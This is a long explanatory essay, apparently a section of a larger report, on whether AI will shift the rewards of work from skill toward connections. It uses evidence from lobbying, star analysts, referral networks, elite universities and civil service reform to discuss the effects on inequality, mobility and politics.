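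Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide, whose contracts brought in $760,000 a year. Their revenue had not been declining beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the senator left and was still about 20% lower three years later. Only 88 lobbyists in the data lost a senator, but the sudden fall is hard to explain by anything other than the lost connection. Losing a member of the House of Representatives, who usually has less power than a senator, made no clear difference on average.

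The losses depended on how much power the politician had held. Lobbyists lost 36% of their revenue when a senator on the Finance Committee left and 31% when one on Appropriations did. In the House, they lost 35% when a member of Ways and Means, the tax-writing committee, left. Lobbyists who had worked for politicians on none of the most powerful committees had no measurable loss. Clients were apparently paying for access to someone who could change a bill.

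The remaining 76% of revenue reflects more than expertise, because a former aide also knows many other people in Congress. The 24% that is lost includes the value of knowledge as well as friendship. Someone who has worked for a senator for years knows how the senator thinks and what voters back home want, and that knowledge loses its value when the senator leaves office.

### Following the issue or the politician

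*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) covered the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. It counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was only $500, and lobbyists did not give more readily to politicians who were gaining prominence, so the donations probably reflect existing relationships. But donations are a rough measure of connection, capturing only about 40% of the ties between aides and former bosses that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used.

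Politicians sometimes change committees, which makes it possible to test whether lobbyists rely on expertise or on connections. If a congressman moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who relies on expertise should keep working on health, while one who relies on the congressman should start working on defence. Bertrand and colleagues counted the issues that were new to both the politician and the lobbyist after such a move. The average pair had 0.16 new issues in common, and the number was between 17% and 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on which differences between lobbyists and between politicians the comparison controlled for. Lobbyists who did not specialise in an issue followed their politicians most, and those from the opposite party to their politician did not follow at all.

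Lobbyists' expertise mattered too. In theory, a politician learns more from advisers with opposing biases, because each knows the other could expose an exaggeration. A politician who wants information should therefore be more willing to deal with the other party's specialists than with its non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues classed about a quarter of lobbyists as specialists, meaning that at least a quarter of the value of their work each year concerned a single issue. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the opposite party, compared with 17% of the non-specialists. But opposite-party specialists made up less than 8% of a typical politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

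The reports also show what clients paid. The table gives the extra fee when a contract's team included a specialist in one of the contract's issues, and when it included someone connected to a politician working on those issues. Both comparisons adjust for team size, year and issues.

| Contracts compared | Extra for a specialist | Extra for a connection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts with lobbying firms | 3.3% | 8.0% | 2.4 |
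| Only lobbyists listed in a professional directory | 3.5% | 9.7% | 2.8 |
| The same, allowing for lobbyists' political backgrounds | 5.1% | 8.7% | 1.7 |

In lobbying, the return to connections (r_c) is about twice the return to skill (r_s), at least as measured by fees. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that a connection is worth more than $116,000 a year per lobbyist. When they followed individual lobbyists across different teams, those with at least five connections still brought in 6% to 10% more per contract, but specialists brought in no more than other lobbyists. Neither study could observe lobbyists' own pay.

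They also tested whether expertise was worth more when combined with connections and found no sign that it was. Cowen's claim that networks will be most valuable to the most productive people depends on such an effect. But they measured expertise by specialisation, which is a poor measure of productivity, since a lobbyist can work only on health care for ten years without being good at the job.

Connections may pay lobbyists better than expertise because they are harder to acquire. When spending on an issue rose by 10%, about 5% more lobbyists worked on it. Many of the newcomers were not specialists, and the existing specialists did not earn more. Firms can also get technical knowledge from industry or universities. Political ties were harder to replace. When Republicans held power, lobbyists linked to their party brought in up to 30% more than those linked to the Democrats.

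John Boehner, then a Republican congressman, said in a 2006 speech that members of Congress rely on people they know because only a long-standing relationship lets them tell honest lobbyists from those with every reason to mislead. This resembles a referral, except that the politician relies on the relationship again each time the lobbyist calls.

Expertise was therefore cheap in lobbying long before AI could draft a briefing. Other professions might become similar if AI makes their knowledge easy to buy. But the two studies do not show that the return to connections rises as expertise gets cheaper, because neither followed the industry through such a change. The ratio r_c ÷ r_s in the wage equation would be high even if the return to connections had never changed.

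### Whether clients follow the person

A lobbyist can demand a large share of the fees if their clients would follow them to another firm. If the clients would stay with the firm, it can keep most of what the connection earns. The same is true of lawyers, consultants and bankers.

The best-known evidence comes from stock analysts. Boris Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria followed 1,052 star analysts at American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. A magazine chose the stars by polling the fund managers who used their research, so the rankings reflected clients' opinions. In 2004 they reported that stars' performance fell by about 20% on average after they moved to another bank and had not recovered five years later. A later study by Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda found no significant decline among analysts who moved to a bank with better resources or who took colleagues with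 them.

Fund managers could still telephone an analyst who had changed employers, but they thought less of the analyst's work. Part of what they had valued must have come from the bank, including its sales staff and the analyst's colleagues. Relationships among colleagues can improve the work itself as well as determine who gets it. Deming cites a study by Yiqun Chen that found fewer heart patients died when the doctor who performed the procedure and the doctors who provided follow-up care had worked together before.

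Clients seem more attached to individual advisers in personal finance. In 2004 several large American brokerages agreed to let departing advisers take clients' names and contact details, and many other firms joined later. Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker compared firms before and after they joined and found that clients' money tended to follow the adviser. Someone choosing a pension adviser may care more about the person than a fund manager does about an analyst.

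Rules about keeping clients after leaving a firm also affect who benefits. Law firms in the United States generally cannot bar a departing partner from serving old clients, because professional rules forbid it. Consulting firms commonly make staff promise not to approach clients for some time after they leave. If AI made client relationships more valuable, a law partner could probably capture more of the gain than a consultant.

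### When expert work becomes cheap

Deming argues that if AI automates most of a production process and one human step remains, that step becomes more valuable, and suggests that it may often be winning the customer's trust and making the sale. He draws on Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which a single mistake can ruin the whole product.

Suppose a consulting project earns $100,000, but only if the analysis is right and the client trusts it enough to act. The analysis is right 70% of the time. An ordinary consultant wins the client's trust 50% of the time, and one who has known the client for years does so 80% of the time. The relationship adds 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.5) × $100,000 = $21,000 to the project's expected earnings. If AI makes the analysis right 95% of the time, the relationship adds $28,500, because the analysis the client trusts is more likely to be right.

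This example assumes the project still earns $100,000, which may not hold if every consultancy can buy the same AI and clients can get the analysis cheaply elsewhere. Suppose instead that a company needs legal advice, and competition between firms has driven a stranger's price down to the cost of the work. Bad advice would cost the company $1 million, and the company believes a stranger is 2 percentage points more likely than its usual lawyer to give it. The company will then pay its usual lawyer up to $20,000 more than it would pay a stranger.

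| | Cost of the work | Extra for the known lawyer | Total fee | Share paid for the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 25% |
| AI does most of the work | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 67% |
| AI also lets the client check the advice | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 33% |

In the second row, the relationship accounts for most of the fee, but the lawyer earns no more per client than before. The lawyer gains only by serving more clients, which may be possible if AI saves time or if lower fees lead companies to ask for advice more often. In the third row, the client uses AI to review the advice, which reduces the extra risk of hiring a stranger to half a percentage point. The lawyer would then need four times as many clients to earn as much from relationships as before.

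Whether relationships gain value therefore depends on whether clients can check what they buy. A laboratory market experiment by Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr, published in 2004, supports this. When the rules guaranteed quality, most trades were one-off deals, and traders did not care whom they dealt with. When sellers could cheat on quality, buyers and sellers formed long-term relationships and made private offers to partners they trusted.

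Clients on Upwork, who often buy work they can inspect, such as a translation or a logo, began to give more weight to price. A company that won't learn for years whether its tax advice was sound has more reason to stay with an adviser it knows, unless it trusts an AI model to check the advice.

### Human contact as a scarce good

Some economists expect people to keep buying from people even when machines do the work just as well. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas predicts that as AI makes goods cheap, people will spend a growing share of their money in a "relational sector", where human involvement is part of what the customer values. Imas compares this with how American workers left farms, which once employed about 40% of them, as food became cheap. Richer households already spend a larger share of their money on things that involve human attention, so rising incomes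 would push spending the same way.

Fortune (2026) recounts Imas's main example, Starbucks, which cut staff and automated its coffee-making, then reversed course and hired more baristas. The company credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic mugs and comfortable seats, which are not human labour. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that customers were paying for human contact.

In a more informative experiment, which Imas described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, people bid real money for an art print made by either a person or AI. When only one copy existed, they valued the human print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, the value of the human print fell a lot, while the value of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks that buyers of the single human print felt a connection with the artist, and that people already saw AI art as a commodity. *Will I Still Have a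 Job?* (Caeldries, 2026) describes related experiments by Imas and Mandel in which people bid less for an artwork the more AI had contributed to it.

Imas does not expect everyone to become a performer or an artist. AI might do all of a doctor's paperwork, for example, while patients pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. But Imas says economists lack data on how much extra customers would pay, and for which tasks.

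In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the economist Phil Trammell doubts that this demand will be enough to keep the labour share high. Trammell accepts that people can have enough of a machine-made good. If each unit sells for $1 when there are 100 units and 40 cents when there are 200, total spending on the good falls from $100 to $80, which leaves more to spend on people. But machines also create new kinds of goods. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian centuries ago who expects machines to provide all the yurts, yogurt and horse-like transport anyone could want. This person might conclude that people would spend nearly all their money on singers. People instead found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share.

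Caeldries adds that cheap substitutes limit what people will pay for a human to do the work. If an AI tutor costs $10 a month, parents who prefer a human tutor may still refuse to pay $60 an hour. Pay would also stay low if many people who lost other jobs competed to do the same work.

Even if Imas is right, most of this spending would not raise the return to connections. A café customer who wants a human barista is usually happy with any friendly one, and the people who bid on the print did not need to know the artist. If customers will pay for any human being, the term a in the wage equation rises, because every worker has that advantage. If they pay more for warm and attentive people, the return to social skill rises. The return to connections rises only where customers want a particular person they already have a relationship with, such as the doctor who has treated them for twenty years.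 A café chain can sell human contact without a personal relationship, whereas before industrialisation, Imas points out, people got both together because they knew the baker and the weaver who supplied them.

The relationships might not carry over from one setting to another either. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people compete for status within separate fields, each with its own rules and hierarchy, and expects the relational sector to be divided the same way. Someone well liked among San Francisco collectors might have to start over in London.

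### AI that persuades

AI may also compete for the human part of the work. Wong scored 746 American occupations on how much they depend on dealing with people, including caring, persuading and negotiating. Those that depended more on this tended to be more exposed to AI, mostly because jobs that involve people often involve complex thinking too. After allowing for that, the link nearly disappeared on general measures of exposure. It was clearer on a measure designed for language models, because people persuade, negotiate and teach largely through language.

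Experiments show that AI can do some of this work. In a 2025 study of online debates involving 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political views, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people, although the effect weakened when recipients learned that AI had written them.

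In surveys that Caeldries cites, 79% of customers strongly preferred human customer service to an AI agent, and 42% said they would pay extra for access to a person. In practice, people do not always choose a person. In the hiring experiment in the Philippines, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer.

If AI becomes as persuasive as a good salesperson, the return to social skill could fall, and Deming acknowledges that this would weaken the case that the human step will pay well. A connection is harder for AI to copy. A program could write a lobbyist's arguments, but it would not have spent six years in the senator's office, so the senator would have no more reason to trust it than any other stranger. It also can't introduce an accountant to a former flatmate it has never met.

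Clients can also develop a relationship with an AI service. A company that has used the same AI adviser for ten years and found its advice reliable may trust it as it once trusted a lawyer. Part of the return to that relationship would then go to the service's owner instead of to workers as wages.

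## What a shift toward connections would do to inequality and mobility

People tend to know others like themselves, and children get many of their first contacts from their parents. A shift toward rewarding connections could therefore change how closely children's pay follows their parents' pay, as well as how unequal pay is. If chance alone decided who had useful contacts, the shift would mostly add luck to people's pay.

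### Friendship across class lines

Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital I*, used 21 billion Facebook friendships to measure how often Americans befriend people of other classes. They ranked 72.2 million users aged 25 to 44 by socioeconomic status, an index that combines measures such as education and average neighbourhood income. For people in the bottom half of the ranking, 38.8% of friends came from the top half, compared with 70.6% for people in the top half. Top-half people have about 25% more friends, so 55.6% of the bottom half's friends would come from the top half if class had no effect on friendship.

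The separation is sharpest at the top. Across most of the ranking, someone 10 places higher has friends who rank about 4 places higher on average. Within the top tenth, someone 10 places higher has friends who rank almost 10 places higher. People in the top tenth make up only 2.5% of the friends of people in the bottom tenth.

Poor children do better in places where the classes mix. Chetty and colleagues estimate that children of low-status parents would earn 20% more as adults if they grew up in counties with as much cross-class friendship as the average child of high-status parents has. According to *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots*, a measure of cross-class friendship predicts about two-thirds of the differences in upward mobility between American communities. Tight-knit friendship groups and high rates of volunteering, which are also called social capital, were not strongly linked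 to mobility.

None of this evidence measures the return to connections, because richer friends could help a teenager in ways other than recommending them for a job, such as explaining how to apply to university or making a professional career seem normal. Places with more cross-class friendship may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, although the link remained after they adjusted for income, education, ethnic mix and household structure.

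### How a bad start can last

Differences in contacts can also make a temporary setback permanent. In Calvó-Armengol and Jackson's model, from *The Effects of Social Networks on Employment and Inequality*, each person has a 10% chance each week of hearing about a job, and each worker has a 1.5% chance each week of losing theirs. Unemployed people who hear about a job take it, and employed people pass the news to an unemployed friend. Someone with no friends is unemployed 13.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for someone with one friend.

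If everybody keeps looking for work, two groups with the same pattern of friendships end up with the same employment rate, even if one started with a much lower rate. The gap can last if staying in the labour market is costly, for example because it requires training, and people can give up for good. Each person who gives up stops passing job news to friends, some of whom then give up too. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson simulated groups of four people who all know each other, and 26% dropped out when everyone started with a job, compared with 93% when nobody did.

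Friendship explains only a small part of that gap. People who start without a job lose some pay at once, and under the costs assumed in the simulation, this alone raises the drop-out rate by up to 50 percentage points. The gap is still 50 points in very large groups, where one friend's departure hardly matters. Friendship accounts for roughly the remaining 17 points in groups of four and about 8 points in groups of sixteen. Jackson's related model in *Networks in Labor Markets* extends the idea to pay, predicting that workers can expect to earn more when their friends, or their friends' friends, have better jobs.

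If automation eliminated an occupation all at once, its workers would resemble the group in the model that starts without jobs. But they would also know people in other trades, so the model probably overstates how many would give up looking for work.

*The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) examines the effects of job referrals across generations. In its model, each retiring worker refers one young person to the firm, which can see how good that person is and either hires them or picks someone at random from everyone who is left. Young people with two or more referrals also earn more, because firms bid against each other for them.

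Suppose two groups each have 100 young people, and 100 retiring workers each refer one young person at random from their own group. If each group has 50 of the retiring workers, about 39 young people in each group get at least one referral. If one group has 80 and the other 20, about 55 and 18 do. The second arrangement gives the favoured group more jobs and better pay. It also wastes referrals, because about 19 members of that group get two or more, and firms learn about only about 73 young people in total instead of 79.

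Homophily does not cause inequality by itself here. Two groups that start equal stay equal even if each refers only its own members. An existing gap between them usually fades, though this could take many generations if homophily is strong.

The gap between groups can become permanent when young people must pay for an education before they know whether anyone will refer them for a job. Members of the group with fewer referrals gain less from education, so fewer of them study, fewer get hired, and the next generation also has fewer referrals. In one simulation, where a good worker produces 1 and a bad worker produces 0, the two groups end up equal if education costs 0.01 but never do if it costs 0.075.

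In this model, halving the difference between good and bad workers has the same effect as doubling the cost of education. So if AI narrows that difference and education costs as much as before, a gap that would have faded could last. This is an inference, since Bolte and colleagues did not model automation. Their example also does not show how high the cost must be before equality breaks down.

### Less inequality, less mobility

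The wage equation shows how a fall in the return to skill could make pay more equal while tying it more closely to family background. In this invented example, only skill and connections affect pay, and both vary continuously across the population with a standard deviation of 1. Children whose parents earn one standard deviation more than average have, on average, 0.3 standard deviations more skill and 0.6 standard deviations more connections. The table uses the returns from the hourly pay table in the opening section.

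| | r_s | r_c | High earner's pay ÷ low earner's | Pay of children of high earners ÷ children of low earners | Correlation between parents' and children's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.36 | 1.43 | 0.42 |
| Skill pays less | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Connections pay more | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| Both pay less, skill most of all | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.50 |

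When the return to skill halves, a high earner (one standard deviation above the average) goes from making 2.36 times as much as a low earner (one standard deviation below) to 1.61 times as much. The pay gap between their children also shrinks, but by less, so parents' pay predicts 25% of the remaining differences in children's pay, up from 18%.

The correlation rises to 0.50 in all three cases because it depends only on the ratio of the two returns, so it can't be used alone to distinguish these economies.

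Economists often measure mobility differently, by the percentage by which a child's pay rises when the parents' pay is 1% higher. This elasticity falls from 0.42 to 0.28 for the first children to work under the lower return to skill, because their pay is less spread out than their parents' pay was. If children's advantages depend on their parents' rank rather than on the amount the parents earn, the elasticity rises to 0.50 a generation later. Early data on the children of the AI era could therefore make mobility appear to improve while it was getting worse.

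The result depends on the assumptions. If children inherited skill and connections equally, at 0.3 each, the correlation between parents' and children's pay would rise only from 0.36 to 0.39. If luck, employers, local conditions and similar influences account for half of the differences in pay at the start, and automation doesn't change them, the correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.24, because they then account for more of the remaining inequality. A lower return to skill makes children's pay depend more on their parents' pay only if these other influences are fairly small or also shrink.

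Lower inequality with lower mobility would also be unusual. Countries with more inequality tend to have less mobility, a pattern the economist Alan Krueger named the Great Gatsby Curve in 2012. Bolte and colleagues point out that in American data the relationship disappears once researchers control for cross-class friendship. This is consistent with the idea that friendship links inequality and mobility. If so, inequality could fall without much gain in mobility if the classes stayed as separate as they are now.

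Althoff and Reichardt's forecast that AI will narrow the gap between high and low earners therefore leaves open what will happen to mobility.

### How much networks add to inequality now

Kenneth Arrow and Ron Borzekowski tried to estimate in 2004 how much of the inequality in Americans' pay comes from differences in contacts. Education, experience and other factors recorded in surveys explain only about half of the differences in pay. In their simulations, differences in how many firms a worker had ties to could account for about 15% of the rest, or 7% to 8% of the total. They simulated the ties because no survey had counted them, so the figure shows only what such differences could produce.

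An average like this combines contacts that have opposite effects. In the simulations by Lester and colleagues, business contacts widen inequality, while friends and relatives narrow it. Without friends and relatives, the less able workers in low-skill jobs would earn less and be 6 percentage points more likely to be unemployed.

Family help can reduce mobility even while it reduces inequality. A father who gets his son into the warehouse where he works may save the son from unemployment, which raises pay at the bottom, but the son also ends up in the same kind of job as his father. A neighbour's son whose father is out of work gets no such help. The simulations include job offers that come through relatives but not what the relatives earn, so they can't show how the two effects compare.

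The effect of a shift toward connections would depend on which connections gained value. If employers who distrust applications turned to former colleagues' opinions, the gains would go mainly to people who are already doing well. If small firms started hiring more of their employees' children for ordinary jobs, inequality might fall. Saloi predicts that families will keep the well-paid work for themselves, which would raise inequality and lower mobility.

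### Classmates and clubs at the top

Two studies of elite universities come closest to showing how contacts work at the very top. One is Seth Zimmerman's 2019 study of Chile, where admission to the most selective universities depended on test scores. Applicants just above the cutoff for an elite business-focused programme were almost identical to those just below it. Those above the cutoff later held 44% more leadership positions in companies and were 51% more likely to reach the top 0.1% of incomes.

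Nearly all the gains went to men from expensive private schools. Women, and men from other schools, gained almost nothing from admission to the same programmes, so better teaching is unlikely to explain the gains. Men from private schools were also especially likely to end up running a company with someone from a similar background who had been in the same programme at the same time.

Valerie Michelman, Joseph Price and Zimmerman found a similar pattern at Harvard in the 1920s and 1930s, where exclusive clubs dominated social life. Students from prestigious private schools got lower grades than other students but were more likely to join the clubs. Club members later earned 32% more than other students and more often worked in finance. That comparison alone does not show that the clubs raised pay, because they chose young men who would probably have done well anyway.

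The university's room assignments provide a better test, because chance decided which students lived near high-status classmates. Living near them made private-school students more likely to join clubs and go into finance, but had no such effect on other students. In both countries, people from outside the elite who got close to it still did not make contacts there, or could not use them.

Neither study separates the return to connections from other advantages of a private-school background, such as a manner that employers like. The Harvard evidence is also almost a century old. But both suggest that the wage equation is too simple at the top, because a connection can be worth a great deal to someone from the right family and very little to a classmate who isn't. If AI raised the value of such connections, opening elite universities to more students would do less for mobility than it might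 seem.

### If capital earns nearly everything

Wages might also come to matter much less than who owns the machines. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where computers can do any valuable work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. A worker then earns at most what it would cost to have computers do the same job. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of an accountant's work costs $40, no firm will pay the accountant more than $40 an hour, however rich the economy becomes.

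In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or advancing science. They may leave other work, such as hospitality or live performance, to people. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch, but using it elsewhere may be more valuable. People who do such work keep their jobs, but their pay is capped too.

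The labour share then shrinks towards zero. Suppose replacing every worker would take 1 unit of computing power. If the economy has 1 unit in addition to its workers, the labour share is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. With 99 units, it is at most 1%.

In this model, total wages cannot fall below today's level, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce now. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production needs another scarce input, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

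Connections would matter less to inequality if wages became a smaller share of income. In a hypothetical economy, income per person is $100,000, of which $60,000 is wages. A connection that raises pay by 10% is worth $6,000, or 6% of average income. If income per person grows to $2 million and wages to $80,000, the same connection is worth $8,000, or 0.4% of average income. The return to skill would also shrink relative to average income. Most inequality would then come from who owned computing power, and most of the link between parents' and children's incomes would come from inheriting it.

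But for someone who owns nothing, the $8,000 would matter about as much as the $6,000 does now. The objection shows that connections at work would have little effect on total inequality, though they could still decide which people who depend on wages lived comfortably. Restrepo's model can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because it assumes that firms pay workers exactly what they add to output, so no job pays a rent and knowing somebody never helps.

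Rents could be large during the transition. If AI abilities arrive in sudden jumps, Restrepo expects workers whose tasks computers can't yet do to earn high premiums for a time, while others see their pay drop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this to the American building trades, where construction workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other projects. Staiger found that parents help their children get jobs of this kind. If the transition takes decades, a generation's mobility could depend partly on who has relatives in the trade.

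Connections might also help people become owners. Paul Gompers and co-authors reported in 2020 that American venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, found only about 10% of their deals through founders who approached them without an introduction. Most deals came through colleagues, other investors or the venture capitalists' own searches. Cowen's remark that talented people will still need someone to fund them applies much better to ownership than to wages.

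How much this matters depends on who owns the computing power. Anyone with savings can buy shares in a publicly listed company, and connections don't lower the price. Lichtenberg quotes the investment manager Larry Fink's figure that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets, and most of them probably lack money rather than contacts. If private firms own most of the computing power and choose their investors, knowing the right people would matter more.

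### Remedies that target networks

Governments usually respond to inequality with taxes and benefits. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* argues that money alone does little for mobility in the long run, because it leaves people with the same contacts. It recommends combining financial help with mentoring, internships and changes to the mix of pupils in schools.

Bringing rich and poor people together would solve only part of the problem. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, estimate that about half of the social gap between rich and poor exists because they go to different schools, churches and workplaces. The other half exists because poorer people befriend richer ones less often even in the same places. The Harvard dormitories are an extreme example of this.

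Professional networking sites could affect both inequality and mobility, because they suggest whom to contact. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) models such a site. In the model, each person wants one job but may hear of several, and passes the spare ones to contacts. Keeping up a contact takes time unless the site recommended that contact.

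Suppose a privileged person has a 20% chance of not hearing about any job directly and a 30% chance of having a spare one to pass on. For an unprivileged person, the chances are 60% and 10%. Each person has one contact, and a contact takes as much effort from each side as a 4-percentage-point increase in the chance of a job would be worth to them. The table shows how much a contact improves each person's chance of a job.

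| Contact between | Gain to the first | Gain to the second | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two privileged people | 6 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| A privileged and an unprivileged person | 2 points | 18 points | 20 points |
| Two unprivileged people | 6 points | 6 points | 12 points |

The mixed contact produces the most jobs, but the privileged person turns it down because a gain of 2 points doesn't justify the effort of connecting. Privileged people therefore connect with each other even though they have no preference for their own group. If the site recommends the mixed contact, connecting takes no effort, so the privileged person accepts.

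In Dwork and colleagues' model, recommending more contacts between the groups raises total welfare, provided the groups start far enough apart. A site that recommends nothing can leave people in the model more unequal than they would have been without the site. Dwork and colleagues note that, in practice, people on such sites accept connection requests from members of minorities less often, so a recommendation may not be enough to get the privileged person to accept.

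Bolte and colleagues suggest a different change that would not require new friendships. When an applicant has no referral, employers may suspect that another firm has already rejected them. If a job site showed which applicants had never had a referral, firms would prefer them to people whom others had rejected. In their model, this raises total output and the employment of the group with fewer contacts.

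A temporary rule that makes firms hire more people from that group can also have lasting effects, because the new employees refer others. Bolte and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Conrad Miller, which found that the effects of affirmative action in American firms outlasted the rules. This is evidence for the mechanism, though firms might also have kept recruiting methods they adopted while the rules applied. In the model, a large intervention can backfire for a while, because firms that see more referred candidates may lower their standards for them, which helps the group that still has more referrals.

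A programme's effect can also depend on whom it helps. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson simulated paying two people in a network of eight to stay in the labour market. When staying cost little, paying two people far apart in the network worked best, because each could encourage different friends. When staying cost more, paying two people with friends in common worked best, because one working friend was no longer enough to keep someone looking for a job. The differences were small, at most about 5 percentage points in the share of people who stayed.

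The recruiters in Malawi showed that men could refer qualified women when asked, so a simple request can widen an existing network. Job-seekers can also learn to build networks. In an experiment in South Africa that Laurel Wheeler and co-authors published in 2022, some job-readiness classes included training in using LinkedIn. People in those classes were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a job at the end of the programme than people in the other classes, and the advantage lasted for at least a year. Most of the gain seems to have come from using the site to learn about employers, which people can do without knowing anybody.

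## What a shift toward connections would do to politics

The South African classes helped people build networks. Governments can also change how much a network is worth, because they set the rules for public hiring and many of the rules that private firms follow. People who gain from connections therefore have a reason to influence those rules.

Suppose automation lowers the return to skill and raises the return to connections. Politics could then change in three steps:

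1. People put less effort into study and more into getting to know those who can hire, fund or promote them.
2. People who owe their positions to connections defend discretion, meaning the freedom of managers and officials to choose whom they like.
3. People without connections stop believing that effort pays, and vote differently or stop voting.

More discretion would raise the return to connections again, so the process could feed itself.

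The loss of faith in fair rewards has the least evidence behind it. In a 2005 model by the economists Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos, voters who think that luck, birth and connections decide who gets rich choose high taxes. High taxes discourage effort, so luck and connections explain more of the differences in income, and the belief comes true. Voters who think effort decides choose low taxes, and their belief also comes true. In that model, a shift toward connections would lead to more redistribution, but disappointed voters might instead give up on politics or back whoever promises to punish insiders.

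The evidence for the other two steps is better, and it comes mostly from public jobs that switched between hiring by patronage and hiring by exam. Under patronage, officials fill jobs at their own discretion, often with friends, relatives or political supporters.

### Federal clerks after 1883

For much of the nineteenth century, American politicians who won office gave federal jobs to their supporters, who often had to hand part of their wages back to the party. In 1881 Charles Guiteau shot President James Garfield, partly because he felt Garfield owed him a government post, according to the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024). The Pendleton Act of 1883 required open, competitive exams for some federal jobs. It covered about 10% of federal jobs at first and roughly 90% by the 1950s, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years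 of the merit-based civil service*.

Moreira and Pérez (2022), in *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?*, found newspaper advertisements for exam tutors from the year the Act passed, and nearly 150,000 people sat the exams in the first decade. This is evidence that people quickly change what they invest in when the route to a good job changes, although AI might cause a change in the opposite direction.

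In Washington, the Act required exams for clerical and technical posts in the middle of the hierarchy but not for labourers or bureau chiefs. To find out who gained, Moreira and Pérez compared how the backgrounds of newly hired men changed in the two kinds of post between 1871 and 1893, using personnel records that they matched to the census. They could observe the parents of only 12% of employees, though men hired by exam were no easier or harder to match than others.

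Exams made connections matter less in hiring. Men hired by exam were less likely to have a father in government, to have grown up in Washington or to come from a county that had voted for the party in power. But they also came from richer families, which ranked on average six places higher on a national wealth scale from 0 to 100. The share whose fathers were professionals rose by 5 percentage points, or nearly half, while the share whose fathers were blue-collar workers fell by about as much. The share of immigrants fell by 4 points and the share of immigrants' children by 7. The share of Black employees, which was already low, did not change. The richest families were overrepresented before the reform and remained so.

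The exams tested basic skills. Most applicants had to spell, copy a text, write neatly and do arithmetic, and 55% of those with only an ordinary public schooling passed. But officials chose from the four highest scorers, and by 1893 only 23% of the people who had passed in the previous decade had got a job. A slightly better education could therefore still decide who was hired.

Moreira and Pérez explain the result by treating access to a job as a mixture of education and connections:

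score = w × education + (1 − w) × connections

An exam raises w, the weight on education. Poorer applicants gain from it only if they lag further behind in connections than in education. The table shows the gaps between the average middle-class and the average working-class applicant in two invented societies, in standard deviations.

| | Gap in education | Gap in connections | Gap in score when w = 0.2 | Gap in score when w = 0.8 |
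|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections spread fairly evenly | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Connections concentrated in rich families | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

Washington in the 1880s was like the first society. Party machines, local organisations that traded jobs for votes, gave immigrants and city workers ties to politicians that their schooling would never have given them. Exams hurt poor applicants most when they came from states where schooling was most unequal. Imperial China may have been like the second society. Exams there replaced a system that favoured hereditary nobles, and historians have estimated that 40% to 60% of successful candidates came from outside the elite.

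If AI made connections matter more and skill matter less, working-class applicants would gain in the first society and lose in the second, where parents pass on more connections than skill. The mobility example in the previous section assumed the second. The separation of rich and poor in American friendships suggests that this is closer to the truth today, but education is unequal too, and evidence from the nineteenth century can't settle the question. Civil service reform also had different effects in city governments than in Washington. Nicholas Kuipers and Alexander Sahn found that it increased the share of immigrants working for small and medium-sized American cities, possibly because it also gave existing staff job security.

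### What the insiders did

Politicians who controlled appointments resisted giving them up. Congress set up a civil service commission in 1871 and stopped funding it in 1875. The Republicans backed the Pendleton Act only after the Democrats won the House in 1882. They expected to lose the presidency in 1884 and wanted to protect their own appointees from dismissal. Insiders may therefore accept hiring rules when they expect someone else to take over the hiring.

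Officials also found ways around the exams. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024), a study of customs offices, found that the reform led managers to hire more people for posts that did not require an exam. New employees in exam posts had better professional backgrounds and stayed longer, but the offices did not collect revenue much more cheaply. A Cato Institute article on the same research reports little improvement even after 20 years. The top managers, who seem to have mattered most for performance, still got their jobs the old way.

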